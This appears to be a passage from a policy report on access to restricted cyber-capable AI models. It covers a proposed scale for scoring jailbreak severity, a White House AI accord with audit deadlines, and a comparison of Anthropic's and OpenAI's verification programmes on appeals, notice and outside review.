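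Governments and providers also need a shared way to judge a jailbreak before anyone switches off a model. Anthropic is drafting a scale from 0 to 4 with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other Glasswing partners. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. According to Riegler and colleagues, a finding scores zero if a public tool can produce an equivalent result under comparable conditions. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would have scored zero or close to it. But Anthropic proposed the scale just after a dispute that the scale would have settled in Anthropic's favour, so someone other than Anthropic should do the scoring.

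### What the White House Accord covers

On 29 September 2026, AI developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, making a new set of voluntary commitments. The accord concerns AI in general, which the administration calls "Super Intelligence", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter.

On 3 December the White House set dates for some of the work, Reuters reported. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start before they know which standards to check.

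These measures could help if they expose weak security or a safety team that nobody listens to. They alone do not give a rejected applicant reasons or an appeal, guarantee that a hospital keeps its access, or stop the government from issuing another order like the one in June. An auditor could examine how a company admits and removes customers, but the deadlines don't require it. Amazon and Microsoft, which sell access to Anthropic's restricted models through their cloud services, are not among the six companies.

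### Six questions for a programme

The answers below come from the two companies' published programme terms as they stood in early December 2026. Individual contracts may offer more.

| Question | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Can applicants see what they must prove? | Mostly. It lists evidence for each tier, but meeting the list does not guarantee approval | Partly. Account rules for individuals are detailed, but other factors are broad, such as "risk considerations" |
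| Will a rejected applicant learn why? | It promises a decision, not reasons | No, if an individual fails verification |
| Can someone else overturn the decision? | It lists no appeal. Applicants can reapply after seven days | Support staff cannot. Some individuals get another attempt |
| Does an honest customer get warning before losing access? | It sets no notice period for suspected violations | It sets no general notice period, though it announces when it will retire a model |
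| Does an outsider check the decisions? | Only the top tier has outside involvement, from the US government, which helps to make the decisions | It mentions no outside check |
| Can a critical user keep working if access stops? | Only with Anthropic's generally available models | Only with ordinary models and standard safeguards. Even a purchase does not guarantee Daybreak access |

Anthropic does better on the first question. On the other five, neither company promises much that a customer could rely on in a dispute. A large bank may be able to negotiate a notice period and a named person to call. Fenwick Health, the fictional hospital group, probably can't, so it should arrange its own backup. Every three months, its security team could check the same part of the patient portal with the restricted model, an ordinary public model and an open-weight one, and note what each misses. If the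 team suddenly lost access to the restricted model, it would already know which checks it could still run.
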